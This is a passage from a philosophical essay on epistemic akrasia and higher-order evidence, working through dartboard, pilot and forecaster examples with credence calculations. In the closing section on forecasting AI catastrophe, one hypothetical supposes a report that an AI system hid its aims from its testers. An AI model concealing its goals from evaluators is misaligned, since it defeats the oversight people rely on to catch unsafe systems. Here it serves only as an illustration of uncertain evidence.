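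But the dartboard violates Simple Trust in the same way as the sycophants, because Ring is false given that the rational credence in Ring is at least 0.8. So anyone who uses Simple Trust to separate mild akrasia from the blatant kind has to reject Horowitz's exception. There is some reason to reject it. If you always had exactly the credences your evidence supported, then after every throw you would be 0.8 confident that the dart was on one of the four neighbours of the point it had landed on, and you would be wrong every time.

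### How narrow is the exception?

Weatherson, like Hawthorne and colleagues, accepts that akrasia is rational in the dartboard case but denies that the case is special. He argues for this in *Normative Externalism*, using more complicated counterexamples than theirs.

They first construct cases in which the evidence isn't falsity-guiding. Imagine a pointer that can point to any of 100 positions arranged in a circle. It points to 10, but you can tell its position only to within three places, so you know only that it is somewhere from 7 to 13. Consider the claim that it points to 7, 8, 10, 12 or 13. This claim is true, and your evidence makes it 5/7 likely. But if the pointer were at 7, 8, 12 or 13, the claim would be true and your evidence would make it only 3/7 likely. So it is 4/7 likely that the claim is true but unlikely on your evidence. Because the claim is both true and likely when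 the pointer is at 10, the evidence isn't falsity-guiding in Horowitz's sense.

Horowitz could relax her definition and count evidence as falsity-guiding about a claim if it makes the claim unlikely in most situations where the claim is true. Hawthorne and his co-authors reply that, as a matter of logic, this condition holds whenever it is likely that a claim is both true and unlikely on your evidence. The relaxed definition therefore can't explain why some akratic claims are rational and others aren't.

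They also have an example that even the relaxed definition does not cover. The pointer is again at 10, but you can now tell its position to within two places. The relevant claim is that it points to 8, 10, 12 or 14.

| Pointer's position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Credence the evidence would support | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

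Your credence in the claim should be 0.6, since the claim is true at three of the five positions. You should also have credence 0.6 that your evidence supports a credence below one half in the claim, since it does at positions 8, 9 and 11. But the evidence is misleading only at 8, where the claim is true.

This case is milder than it sounds. The claim is both true and unlikely on your evidence only at 8, so your credence in the akratic combination should be just 0.2, and you have no reason to conclude, as Sam does, that your evidence is probably misleading. A credence of 0.6 is also hardly a belief. If your credence in each half of the combination were 0.9, your credence in the whole would be at least 0.8, and you would, like Sam, expect your evidence to mislead you.

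Your credence should sometimes differ from your estimate of the rational credence even when you know the claim to be true. Suppose that you see unusually well when the pointer is at 15 and can tell that it is at 14, 15 or 16. If it were anywhere else, you could rule out only the position directly opposite, leaving 99 open. The pointer is at 15, so you know that it is at 14, 15 or 16, and your credence in this claim should be 1. But on your evidence, the probability that the pointer is at 14 or 16 is 2/3, and if it were at either, the rational credence in the claim would be only 3/99. Your estimate of the rational credence is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/99, or about 0.35.

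Hawthorne and his co-authors get a similar result in three dimensions with constant eyesight, so the effect doesn't require your eyesight to improve sharply at one point. Suppose you know only that you are in a certain sphere with a one-mile radius, and you are in fact at its centre. About 66% of the sphere's volume lies more than 0.7 miles from its centre, since 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If you were anywhere in this outer crust, your evidence would leave open a sphere of the same size centred on you, most of which would lie outside the original sphere. So you know that you are in the original sphere, but it is likely that your evidence makes this unlikely. The effect gets stronger with more dimensions.

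These models assume that a person's evidence consists of what she knows, and that she can know something without knowing that she knows it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions will find it hard to treat the dartboard as an isolated case. Horowitz also suggests that the dartboard differs from Sam's case because you don't know what your evidence is, whereas Sam knows what his evidence is but not what it supports. Hawthorne and his co-authors answer that this depends on how strictly one uses the word "evidence". Sam knows his evidence in the loose sense that he knows which letters and photographs are in the file, but in that sense you also know yours, because you know how the board looks to you. In the strict sense, Sam may not know his evidence either, since he may be wrong about which facts he has learned from the file. They add that Horowitz gives no reason to think the difference matters.

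They apply the strict sense to a version of Sam's case with ten suspects. Sam remembers that Lucy has no alibi and that each of the other nine has one. Alex tells Sam that about half the time, late at night, Sam mixes up who has an alibi. This gives him little reason to doubt any particular alibi, so he may still know all nine and have strong evidence that Lucy is the thief. But he may not know that he knows them, in which case it may be likely on his evidence that his evidence doesn't support her guilt. They think whether akrasia is rational depends on the details of the case.

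Their remaining counterexamples don't depend on margins of error. In some, a person is wrong about what she believes. An oracle tells a woman that she is required to believe a certain claim if she already believes it, and forbidden to if she doesn't. She thinks she believes it, so she concludes that she is required to. In fact she doesn't believe it. She is akratic because she lacks a belief that she thinks she is required to have, though as far as she can tell she has it. In another example, Plato persuades a man that knowledge excludes belief. The man knows that his wife is a good person, so he concludes that he shouldn't believe it. But knowledge does involve belief, so he believes something that he thinks he shouldn't.

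Other examples involve false theories of rationality. A woman follows Williamson in thinking that nobody should believe what they don't know. She believes that her lottery ticket will lose, knows that she doesn't know this, and concludes that she shouldn't believe it. Suppose that Williamson's theory is false and that she should believe her ticket will lose. Her mistake is about epistemology and seems innocent. Another woman intends to go for a run. She follows Elizabeth Anscombe in thinking that people know what they will do by intending it, without needing evidence. She also holds a false theory of evidence, which implies that her evidence makes it likely she won't go. She can say "I'm going for a run, although my evidence is against it", and the remark isn't so strange once we know her theories.

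A defender of the ban can exempt people who are wrong about what they believe, because the usual complaint about akratic people is that they go against their own judgment, and the woman who consults the oracle doesn't think she is doing so. The false theories are a more serious challenge, since the people who hold them know what they believe. Titelbaum would say that these theories are a priori false and that nobody can rationally accept them, so the dispute here is about his Fixed Point Thesis, not the dartboard.

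### Certainty about what your total evidence supports

The most direct way to avoid all this is to deny that people can rationally be uncertain about which credences are rational. Elga calls this "desperate", because Bill the pilot would have to be certain that he had avoided hypoxia. It also looks dogmatic. In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper tries to dispel this appearance of dogmatism while keeping Rational Reflection.

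His example is Miss Modest, who rationally believes that she is more intelligent than average. She then reads that most people overrate their own intelligence. If she had been certain that her credence was rational, it seems she should have dismissed the research as misleading about her. Skipper answers that she can be certain what her total evidence supports while uncertain what her first-order evidence supports. He proposes that her credence should equal her estimate of the credence her first-order evidence supports, a rule he calls Top-Down Guidance.

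Suppose she is at first 50% confident that her first-order evidence supports a credence of 0.8 and 50% confident that it supports 0.9. Her credence should be 0.85. After reading the research, she thinks her first-order evidence supports either 0.2 or 0.3, with equal probability, so her credence should drop to 0.25. At each stage she can be certain that her total evidence supports the credence she has, because that credence allows for her doubts about how she judged her first-order evidence. She therefore takes the research seriously without ever being akratic.

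This works only if she can be certain what estimate she ought to have. Dorst considers the same rule and argues that it leaves room for doubt about this. The rule must concern the estimate she ought to have, not whatever estimate she happens to have, because if she suddenly felt, for no reason, that her first-order evidence made the claim certain, she shouldn't become certain of it. She could easily know her actual estimate but still not know what it should be. For example, she might wonder whether the research justifies a drop to 0.25 or only to 0.4.

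Skipper agrees that the rule concerns the estimate a person ought to have, and admits that it doesn't by itself rule out rational uncertainty of the kind he rejects. He says his view requires a strong form of internalism, on which nothing that settles what you should believe is hidden from you. It is hard to see why people should be infallible about how much allowance to make for their own failings, since they can make too much or too little. Suppose Bill, the pilot, is certain what his total evidence supports and knows his own credences. Then he is certain whether they match, and if he is rational, he must be certain that they do. Lack of oxygen would have spoiled the match, so he must also be certain that he isn't short of oxygen, even though ground control has just told him that there is a 99% chance that he is.

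In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow offers a less drastic solution. He accepts that people can be wrong about what their evidence is, but argues that such mistakes never make a person akratic if her beliefs fit her evidence perfectly.

Suppose you know that you are looking at either a red wall or a white wall under red light. If the wall is red, you see that it is, and Salow thinks this fact becomes part of your evidence. If the wall is white, your evidence is only that it looks red, which we can suppose supports the claim that it is red to degree 0.9. The wall is in fact white, so your credence that it is red should be 0.9. But you are then also 0.9 confident that your evidence makes it certain that the wall is red, so your estimate of the rational credence is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99. Your credence should therefore be lower than your estimate, and the same is true for any other degree of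 support between 0 and 1.

Salow argues that having evidence for an akratic state doesn't mean that you could rationally be in it. He compares the sentence "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". If you fail to believe that it is raining despite excellent evidence, your evidence supports this sentence. But if you responded by believing that it is raining, you would gain evidence that you believe it, and your evidence would no longer support the sentence. Salow thinks that akratic evidence is unstable in a similar way. What the word "evidence" refers to when you use it depends on which possibilities you take seriously. Once you take the red light seriously, you apply a different standard. If only the wall's appearance counts as evidence by that standard, your evidence is the same whichever wall you face, and your credence and your estimate of the rational credence are both 0.9.

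This removes the akrasia without requiring people to know everything about their evidence, but it makes the meaning of "evidence" change with the speaker's doubts. If someone thinks of the red light and then asks whether her evidence was good before, she may be asking a different question from the one she had in mind earlier. The solution also covers only some cases. Salow relies on examples in which a person lacks evidence she seems to have, and he sees no obvious way to extend the solution to people who have evidence without being able to tell that they have it, or who have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports.

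Salow leaves out cases like the dartboard. When the dart is on (3, 3), you can rule out (3, 1), but for all you know the dart is on (3, 2), and if it were, you couldn't rule out (3, 1). Salow thinks the arguments for such cases are weaker than the argument about the wall, and that someone who believes that people can be wrong about their evidence might still reject them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has argued elsewhere that the conception of evidence behind Williamson's clock would allow biased inquiry, in which a person can arrange to get evidence for the answer she wants. The wall shows how this could happen. Suppose you are 0.9 confident that it is red before you look. If it is red, looking will raise your credence to 1, and if it is white, your credence will stay at 0.9. So looking at the wall could make you more confident that it is red, with no risk of making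 you less confident.

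## Explaining what is wrong with akratic belief by a second standard

Philosophers who reject the enkratic requirement still have to explain why akratic believers look irrational, while those who accept it have to explain why evidence can seem to support akratic beliefs. Philosophers on both sides have answered that we judge beliefs by two standards, and that an akratic belief can meet one and fail the other.

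Lasonen-Aarnio compares two people to show why fit with the evidence can't explain everything that seems wrong with akrasia. Cal and Al both believe a claim that their evidence makes unlikely, but only Al has noticed this. If we only counted how many of their beliefs fit their evidence, Al would do better, because he has the same unsupported belief as Cal and also a supported belief that his evidence makes the claim unlikely. But Al seems to have a fault that Cal doesn't.

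### Good results from bad dispositions

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the extra fault lies in Al's dispositions. Besides asking whether a belief fits the evidence, we can ask whether the person formed and kept it in a way that usually leads to beliefs that fit. In her example, a striker is lost in thought when a pass bounces off her foot and rolls into the goal. The goal counts, but her team can fairly complain that she wasn't concentrating.

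The same applies to someone who ignores the thought "my evidence doesn't support this". When the thought is true, it is a conclusive reason to give up the belief, and seeing this takes no skill. We may sympathise with a juror who misreads complicated evidence, but not with one who accepts that the evidence is against a verdict and believes it anyway. When an akratic person's beliefs all fit her evidence, the thought is false, and Lasonen-Aarnio holds that falsehoods can't be reasons, so the akratic person ignores no real reason. But she would have ignored a real one just as readily, because nobody can heed such thoughts only when they are true. Similarly, a lifeguard who has a realistic illusion of someone drowning and stays in her chair lets nobody drown, but she would also have stayed there if a swimmer had been in trouble.

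Lasonen-Aarnio's criticism applies to the akratic belief itself, because to hold it is to ignore one's own verdict on the evidence. She isn't claiming only that good dispositions are useful. Getting enough sleep also helps people follow their evidence, but a belief isn't faulty just because the person who holds it is tired.

On this account, Aisha follows her evidence if she keeps her credence of 0.99 that she has enough fuel, but she may show a disposition that would serve her badly on other flights. If she lowers her credence, she fails to respond to the evidence from her instruments. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that in some situations people cannot succeed without showing a bad disposition.

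How bad Aisha's disposition is depends on how we measure success. Suppose 100 pilots in her position all stay 0.99 confident of the answers they reached. About 50 have exactly the credence their instruments support, and the other 50 are out by 0.98. If they all drop to 0.5 instead, none has the supported credence, and each is out by 0.49. The average error is 0.49 either way, so staying confident is worse only if we give large errors disproportionate weight. If we square the errors, the average is 0.48 for staying confident and 0.24 for dropping to 0.5. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that weighing successes against failures may need a scoring rule of this kind, but the verdict on Aisha then depends on which rule we choose.

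Lasonen-Aarnio also considers a student who has excellent evidence that he will pass an exam. A fortune-teller convinces him that this belief is irrational, but some mental mechanism stops what she said from affecting anything else he thinks or does. He would still respond to good evidence that one of his beliefs was irrational, so he seems akratic without having a bad disposition. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a thought so cut off from the rest of his mind may hardly count as a belief, which would explain why his akrasia looks less bad.

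### Coherence and blame

Worsnip's distinction between reasons and coherence explains the difference between Cal and Al more simply, since Al is incoherent and Cal isn't. On this view, Aisha's reasons might support being confident that she has enough fuel and also being confident that her evidence doesn't support this, but it would be irrational for her to be confident of both. She could become coherent either by dismissing her doubts about her evidence or by becoming less sure about the fuel, and coherence doesn't favour either option.

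It is unclear why Aisha should care about coherence if she has to go against her reasons to achieve it. According to Lasonen-Aarnio, even some of the best-known defenders of coherence requirements, such as Broome, doubt that we have any reason to be coherent. The title of Silva's *Can Worsnip's strategy solve the puzzle of misleading higher-order apparent evidence?* (2022) points to another problem. Someone who separates reasons from rationality might still think that rational people respond to what their evidence appears to be. But a person's apparent evidence could support a claim and also support doubt that it supports that claim. The conflict would then arise within rationality itself.

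Field, in *Giving Up the Enkratic Principle*, appeals to blame instead of coherence. In her main example, a logic teacher persuades his students, with good arguments, that rationality sometimes requires people to believe contradictions. After class they see the graffiti "The writing on this wall is false", which is the kind of sentence he had in mind. Suppose that rationality in fact forbids contradictory beliefs. Field points out that three plausible claims now conflict:

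1. What rationality requires doesn't depend on a person's own perspective, so the students must not believe the contradiction.
2. People should believe what their total evidence supports, so the students should believe that rationality requires them to believe it.
3. People should have the beliefs they think rationality requires, so the students should believe it.

Field rejects the third claim, which is an enkratic requirement, because she thinks giving up any of the others would be worse. If rationality depended on a person's perspective, for example, any belief could be rational for someone with enough false beliefs to support it. She concludes that the students should accept their teacher's theory without believing the contradiction.

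She explains the appeal of the enkratic requirement by separating what rationality requires from whether a person deserves blame. Someone who steps on your toe in a crowded lift has hurt you, but may not deserve blame. Similarly, students who believe the contradiction break a requirement, but they may be blameless because they trusted an apparent expert. Coherent people are usually blameless too, but not always. One of Field's students ignores the lectures and dismisses the theory as silly, so her beliefs are coherent, but she has handled her evidence badly. Another student, who follows the arguments and accepts the theory but finds it hard to believe the contradiction, is akratic and blameless.

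Field treats doubts about one's own reasoning as a separate puzzle, but she discusses a doctor who has been awake for 36 hours and whose evidence seems to support both a diagnosis and the claim that it doesn't support that diagnosis. If Aisha's evidence is similar, she should have both beliefs, though she may be blameless if she loses confidence about the fuel. This seems backwards, because most people would think that she does better by losing confidence, not just that she can be excused for it.

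### Evidence that a person can't use

Other philosophers suggest that Aisha has good evidence but is not in a position to use it. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, distinguish having justification for a belief from holding that belief in a justified, or well-founded, way.

Silva's *How Doxastic Justification Helps Us Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Evidence* (2016) uses such a distinction to keep the requirements both to follow the evidence and to be coherent. Aisha's instruments support the belief that she has enough fuel, but her belief can't be well-founded while she doubts her calculation. Smithies's *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) also appeals to improper basing, together with his separate account of rationality for imperfect thinkers.

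This explains why the evidence seems to favour one answer and good sense another, but it doesn't settle which credence Aisha should have. Her instruments support 0.99, but she can't hold that credence in a well-founded way. She could easily adopt 0.5, but that credence isn't well founded either if her evidence doesn't support it. Silva would need to add that suspending judgment requires less support than believing does. Otherwise Aisha has no well-founded option, and she faces the dilemma that the distinction was meant to avoid.

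Miriam Schoenfield's solution gives two credences. She distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Before a flight, a pilot could plan to have whatever credence her instruments support, or she could plan to drop to 0.5 on learning that pilots in her situation are right only half the time. We can ask how accurate each plan would make her if she carried it out perfectly, or if she made it and then carried it out as well as pilots at that altitude usually do. We can measure her inaccuracy by the square of the distance between her credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0.

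| Plan | Expected inaccuracy if she follows it perfectly | Expected inaccuracy if she makes it and calculates correctly half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Have the credence the instruments support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Drop to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The steadfast view is right that the first plan is the best one to follow, and people who think Aisha should lose confidence are right that the second is the best one to make. The first plan does badly in the last column because half the time she would end up 0.99 confident of an answer that is almost certainly false.

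One difficulty for Schoenfield's view is that making a plan can have effects unrelated to evidence. Suppose a nervous student calculates best if she plans to be certain of every answer, because this calms her. That may be the best plan for her to make, but it is hardly rational for her to be certain of an answer she knows is doubtful. The view would need to exclude such effects without also excluding the effects of hypoxia, which are the reason for judging plans by the effects of making them.

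### When rationality and accuracy come apart

Christensen thinks people who accept rational akrasia don't need a second standard, because sometimes nothing is wrong with the akratic person. Christensen's example is Chitra, a student whose professors are experts on rationality. They teach her that beliefs based on experience are usually accurate, but that experience never makes it rational to expect one thing over another. They argue for this well, and she doesn't know how controversial it is. At lunch she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her others have, and also confident that this belief is irrational. Christensen thinks both beliefs are rational.

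Anya, the tired medical resident, has reason to think that her dose is wrong, but Chitra's theory gives her no reason to expect the sandwich to poison her. If asked how she could believe something she considered irrational, Chitra would have a sensible answer, but Anya wouldn't.

Chitra's credences violate even Simple Trust, the rule that Dorst designed to allow some doubt about what is rational. The rule also works in reverse, so her credence in a claim, conditional on the rational credence being at most 0.7, should itself be at most 0.7. Suppose she is 0.95 confident that the sandwich will nourish her, and 0.8 confident that the rational credence is at most 0.7. The rule then limits her confidence that it will nourish her to at most 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. It would be silly for her to lower her confidence that much because of a theory of rationality.

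Christensen's other main example is Berto, who is testing a drug that makes people nearly always wrong about whether certain arguments in logic are valid, though they feel clear-headed. Berto has watched videos of himself making these mistakes. This time the pills are a placebo, but he doesn't know it. The experimenters show him a valid argument.

1. Berto thinks it through, and it seems valid to him.
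2. Because of his record, he concludes that it is almost certainly invalid.
3. He accepts a theory on which a rational person in his situation judges the argument correctly and then reverses her verdict.
4. If the argument is invalid, as he now believes, such a person would first judge it invalid and then conclude that it was valid.
5. So he is confident that the argument is invalid, and also that it is irrational for him to think so.

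Berto's case is less convincing than Chitra's because it relies on the theory in step 3. On a rival theory, the argument's seeming valid to him is just more evidence, like a reading from a faulty gauge. The rational response would then be to believe that the argument is invalid, and he wouldn't have to think himself irrational. Christensen rejects this theory because it makes the argument's content irrelevant to whether Berto's opinion of it is rational.

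Chitra's case is open to a different objection, that she isn't really akratic because she uses "rational" for something that has little to do with truth. Christensen answers that people can disagree about rationality as they do about morality, and some respected philosophers also think that rational belief depends partly on moral or practical considerations. This is a good reply, but one could allow her akrasia and still forbid people to believe a claim while thinking that their evidence isn't a reliable sign of its truth. Chitra wouldn't break this narrower rule, because she thinks her past sandwiches are a reliable sign that this one will nourish her and denies only that this makes her belief rational. Christensen could agree that people who break it are usually irrational, but he would say this is because they expect to be inaccurate.

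His examples also count against Lasonen-Aarnio's diagnosis. If Chitra went to medical school and calculated a dose while exhausted, she would have no reason to ignore a warning about her mistakes, because she would expect them to make the dose wrong. If Berto learned that he tends to underrate women's job applications, he would presumably correct for it. Neither has to work out which of their doubts about rationality are true, only whether a belief's being irrational would suggest that it is false. So akratic people needn't have bad dispositions, though Lasonen-Aarnio may still be right about people like Anya and Sam.

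Dorst objects that someone like Berto would expect to lose money by betting rationally. Christensen replies that Berto would expect to lose only if he bet on the belief he mistakenly thinks is rational. Berto should instead bet that the argument is invalid, and he would expect to win that bet.

Christensen grants that Chitra may be imperfect in one respect, because her theory of rationality is false and perhaps she could know this by reflection. But she would have this flaw even if she stopped trusting her sandwiches and so stopped being akratic. He compares akrasia to an apology. Only people who have done something wrong can fittingly apologize, but the apology itself isn't wrong.

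### Doubting the rule about doubt

Christensen also needs rational akrasia to defend higher-order defeat. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, illustrates this with Connie, who believes that people should move their opinions towards those of others who are likely to be right. This view is called conciliationism. She also accepts internalism, a theory of justification, until she learns that most epistemologists reject it, and so she becomes less confident of it. Then she learns that most of them reject conciliationism too. They favour an autonomy theory, on which the rational belief is whatever seems right to a person after her own careful thought. Conciliationism now seems to contradict itself:

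1. It requires Connie to have a low credence in internalism.
2. It also requires her to become confident of the autonomy theory.
3. According to the autonomy theory, it is irrational for her to have a low credence in internalism.
4. People shouldn't have credences that they think are irrational.
5. So conciliationism also requires her to raise her credence in internalism again.

Christensen rejects the fourth step, an enkratic requirement. He thinks Connie should keep her low credence in internalism while believing that this credence is irrational. This makes sense from her point of view, because she thinks most epistemologists are more likely than she is to be right about internalism, whether or not it is rational to agree with them. People who accept the fourth step can adopt Elga's exemption instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others suggest that our attitude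 to such rules is something other than belief.

Christensen's reply works well for the autonomy theory because that theory separates rationality from accuracy. But suppose most epistemologists reject conciliationism because they think it makes people's beliefs less accurate. If Connie comes to agree with them, she has reason to think that giving in to the majority has led her away from the truth about internalism. By Christensen's own account, she can then no longer comfortably keep a credence that she considers irrational. Conciliationism seems to push her both to keep that credence and to give it up, even without an enkratic requirement.

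Christensen could say that Connie is in a dilemma, since he already accepts that rational requirements can conflict. He argues for this with another pilot, Amelia, whose reliable friend has given her a note with two facts about some people they know:

- Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.
- Either Kayla was born in May, or Layla and Lola both were.

Amelia works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. This follows, because if Karla was born in May, Kayla wasn't, so Layla and Lola both were. Then she notices her altitude and realises she may be short of oxygen. If she is 0.95 confident that both facts on the note are true, the laws of probability require her to be at least 0.95 confident of her conclusion. But she has strong evidence that she is bad at this kind of reasoning, so Christensen thinks she should be much less confident of it. She has no new reason to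 doubt the note, so she can't satisfy both requirements.

Neither of these requirements is about what Amelia thinks is rational, so giving up the enkratic requirement, as Field does, doesn't help her. Christensen finds such conflicts unsurprising, because evidence about one's own reasoning can be misleading. Amelia needn't deserve blame for such a conflict, since people, such as someone with delusional schizophrenia, can be irrational without being blameworthy.

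Christensen thinks Amelia's best option, like Aisha's, is to lose confidence, but this leaves open how much her altitude should lower it. If pilots at her altitude made such mistakes only 5% of the time, it would be less clear that she should violate the laws of probability to allow for them. Christensen needs some way to weigh the two requirements, which exposes him to Lasonen-Aarnio's argument against ranking rules.

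### One pilot, one credence

An examiner can consistently give a student full marks for a correct answer and criticise the method she used to reach it, because the examiner is assessing two things. But the student has to decide which answer to write down, and Aisha is in the student's position. Suppose she should continue flying only if she is at least 0.95 confident that she has enough fuel. She should then continue if her credence is 0.99 and turn back if it is 0.5, and a compromise of 0.75 would satisfy neither standard.

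Lasonen-Aarnio and Field can give Aisha a single answer, because they think what she should believe depends on her evidence. Their other standard instead assesses her dispositions or whether she deserves blame. This resolves the conflict, provided her evidence still supports 0.99. They then have to explain why she should turn back. They could say, as Weatherson does about doctors, that a pilot must be sure before she risks her passengers' lives. But if she were alone on the ground, checking the same sums for a small bet and knowing that she got them right only half the time, 0.99 confidence would still seem foolish.

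Worsnip and Schoenfield face a different problem. If Aisha asks which credence she should have, Worsnip's view may give her one answer based on her reasons and another based on coherence. Schoenfield's may give her one answer based on the best plan to follow and another based on the best plan to make. If she then asks which answer to accept, her question has an answer only if there is some further standard for choosing between them. Without one, Worsnip and Schoenfield have only renamed the conflict, though the new names are useful because they show that people who disagree about Aisha may be answering different questions.

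Schoenfield could say that people deciding what to believe should always use the best plan to make. Aisha's credence should then be 0.5. She would be sure that the best plan to follow gives 0.99 or 0.01, but she needn't be akratic, because she wouldn't think her credence violated the standard she was using. But she could also get misleading evidence about which plan is best to make. An expert on hypoxia might wrongly convince her that pilots who plan to trust their first calculation do better than those who plan to drop to 0.5. If the best plan to make still gives 0.5, she would have to either keep that credence against her new belief about which plan is best to make or adopt a different one and violate the plan.

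## A forecaster who doubts her own probability of AI catastrophe

Aisha knows how often pilots at her altitude miscalculate, and she will soon find out whether she had enough fuel. Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe has neither advantage. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For simplicity, she considers only two figures for the credence her evidence supports. She is 0.3 confident that it supports 0.6 and 0.7 confident that it supports 0.1. Her estimate of the supported credence is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

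| View | If her evidence supports 0.6 | If her evidence supports 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast view | Keep 0.6 and drop the doubt | Move to 0.1 and be confident that it is right |
| Level-splitting | Keep 0.6 and keep the doubt | Move to 0.1 and keep the doubt |
| Rational Reflection | Move to 0.25 | Move to 0.25 |

Level-splitters would allow her both the credence and the doubt only if her evidence supports 0.6 and she also has good reason to doubt that it does. She can't settle whether it supports 0.6, and she thinks it probably doesn't. If she knows that level-splitting is correct, she should be 0.7 confident that her credence ought to be 0.1. Moving to 0.1 wouldn't end the mismatch, because she would then be 0.3 confident that her credence was far too low, and her estimate of the credence her evidence supports would still be 0.25. Level-splitters can accept all this, since a theory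 of which credences are rational needn't help people find them. But she therefore can't use level-splitting to defend her 0.6, even to herself.

She can work out 0.25 from what she already knows. But she is certain that her evidence supports either 0.6 or 0.1, and therefore that it doesn't support 0.25. Skipper's distinction lets her say that her first-order evidence supports 0.6 or 0.1, while her total evidence, which includes her reasons for doubt, supports 0.25.

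### Whether "probably" counts as a mistake about rationality

Titelbaum would fault her state whether her evidence supports 0.1 or 0.6, provided that someone could work out which by reflection alone. If it supports 0.1, her credence of 0.6 is the fault, and if it supports 0.6, her doubt is. But his Fixed Point Thesis forbids false *beliefs* about what rationality requires, and she only has a credence of 0.7 that her evidence supports 0.1. People don't usually believe outright something they think has a 30% chance of being false. So if her evidence supports 0.6, she doesn't violate the thesis as Titelbaum states it.

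One could extend the No Way Out argument to her case by adopting an enkratic requirement for credences. On this requirement, no situation permits someone to have a credence while being more than 0.5 confident that the situation forbids it. If her evidence requires a credence of 0.6, every flawless state contains that credence, so no flawless state contains her doubt. But this requirement is much less secure than the ban on outright akratic belief, because the dartboard case is a counterexample to it. Titelbaum could reply that people in the dartboard case don't know what their evidence is, and apply the requirement only to people who do.

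Titelbaum could also treat truths about evidential support like logical truths, which he thinks people should be at least as confident of as they are of anything else. If her evidence supports 0.6, it would then be irrational for her to have 0.7 confidence that it doesn't, or even 0.01. This standard is close to Smithies's ideal, which nearly everyone who puts a number on AI catastrophe must fall short of. So Titelbaum can criticise "probably" only by relying on something stronger than the principle he argues from.

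### How often she should expect her evidence to mislead her

Horowitz's objection to Sam also applies to the forecaster, though less forcefully. Her evidence is misleading if it makes catastrophe more likely than not and none happens, or makes it unlikely and one happens. If she treats catastrophe as independent of what her evidence supports, the probability that her evidence is misleading is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. If she instead trusts her evidence whichever figure it supports, her credence in catastrophe is 0.25 and the probability that her evidence is misleading falls to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19.

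Independence follows from something she would probably accept, that her credence in catastrophe should be 0.6 given that her evidence supports 0.6. That contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to her overall credence of 0.6. The other 0.42 has to come from the possibility that her evidence supports 0.1, so her credence given that possibility must be 0.42 ÷ 0.7 = 0.6 as well. She could avoid independence by being certain of catastrophe given that her evidence supports 0.6. Even then, her credence given that it supports 0.1 would have to be 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, and the probability that her evidence is misleading would be 0.3. She can't reduce that probability to 0.19 without lowering her overall credence.

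Leon would object that evidence can be an imperfect guide without pointing away from the truth, and he would be partly right. If her evidence supports 0.6 and no catastrophe happens, nothing very strange has happened, and this possibility contributes 0.12 to both totals. The totals differ because she gives a probability of 0.42 to the possibility that her evidence supports 0.1 and a catastrophe happens anyway, whereas someone who trusted the evidence would give it 0.07. Like Sam, she has no reason to think that her evidence is so much worse than it looks.

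New Rational Reflection lets you keep 0.8 at the dartboard only because you learn where the dart is by learning which credences are ideal. It isn't obvious that anyone would learn much about AI by learning which credences about AI are ideal. If she would learn nothing about AI that way, the rule's average is 0.25 again, and she can't use the rule to keep 0.6.

The closest parallel to the dartboard is a warning that prevents what it warns of. Suppose that governments can see what the evidence supports, and will act if it makes catastrophe likely but relax if it doesn't. Someone who learned that 0.6 was the ideal credence might then drop to 0.5, and someone who learned that 0.1 was ideal might rise to 0.15. The average would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.255, barely above the 0.25 it would be without these effects. Even if learning that 0.6 was ideal made catastrophe certain, she could keep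 her 0.6 only if learning that 0.1 was ideal raised the probability of catastrophe more than fourfold, and complacency probably wouldn't raise it that much.

Schoenfield's distinction between plans also favours 0.25, if we measure inaccuracy as we did for Aisha and assume the forecaster's evidence is a good guide.

| Plan | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|
| Have whatever credence the evidence supports, and judge this perfectly | 0.135 |
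| Use the average, 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Trust her own reading and stay at 0.6 | 0.310 |

She doesn't know how to carry out the plan with the lowest figure. She tried to follow her evidence and arrived at 0.6, but she thinks she probably failed. The other accounts that use two standards don't supply a figure. Worsnip would call her incoherent, but she could become coherent by giving up either her doubt or 0.6. Lasonen-Aarnio would say that 0.6 may be the right credence but that keeping it shows a bad disposition, and Field might say that she is blameless either way.

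### Three things she might be unsure of

The discussion so far has taken her 0.7 as given. Whether that figure is reasonable, and what she should do about it, depends on how she arrived at it.

She might be unsure what her evidence is. Suppose she relies on a report that an AI system hid its aims from its testers, but she can't remember whether it described a real test or an exercise. Her evidence supports 0.6 if the test was real and 0.1 if she should disregard the report. Titelbaum doesn't object to this doubt, since nobody could settle it by reflection. She should look the report up. If she can't, and the test was in fact invented, her case resembles Salow's wall. Her evidence is then only that she seems to remember a real test, which supports 0.25. But she still thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she has the evidence that supports 0.6, so her estimate of the supported credence is 0.3 ×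 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.355. Her credence of 0.25 differs from this estimate, but it is the lower of the two, so the difference gives her no excuse for staying at 0.6.

She might instead know exactly what her evidence is but be unsure what it supports. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which past cases to compare it with. No earlier technology has killed a tenth of humanity, which suggests a low probability of catastrophe. But less capable groups have often fared badly when they met more capable ones, which suggests a higher probability. Her evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give each comparison. That depends on her prior, the credence she would have before considering the evidence.

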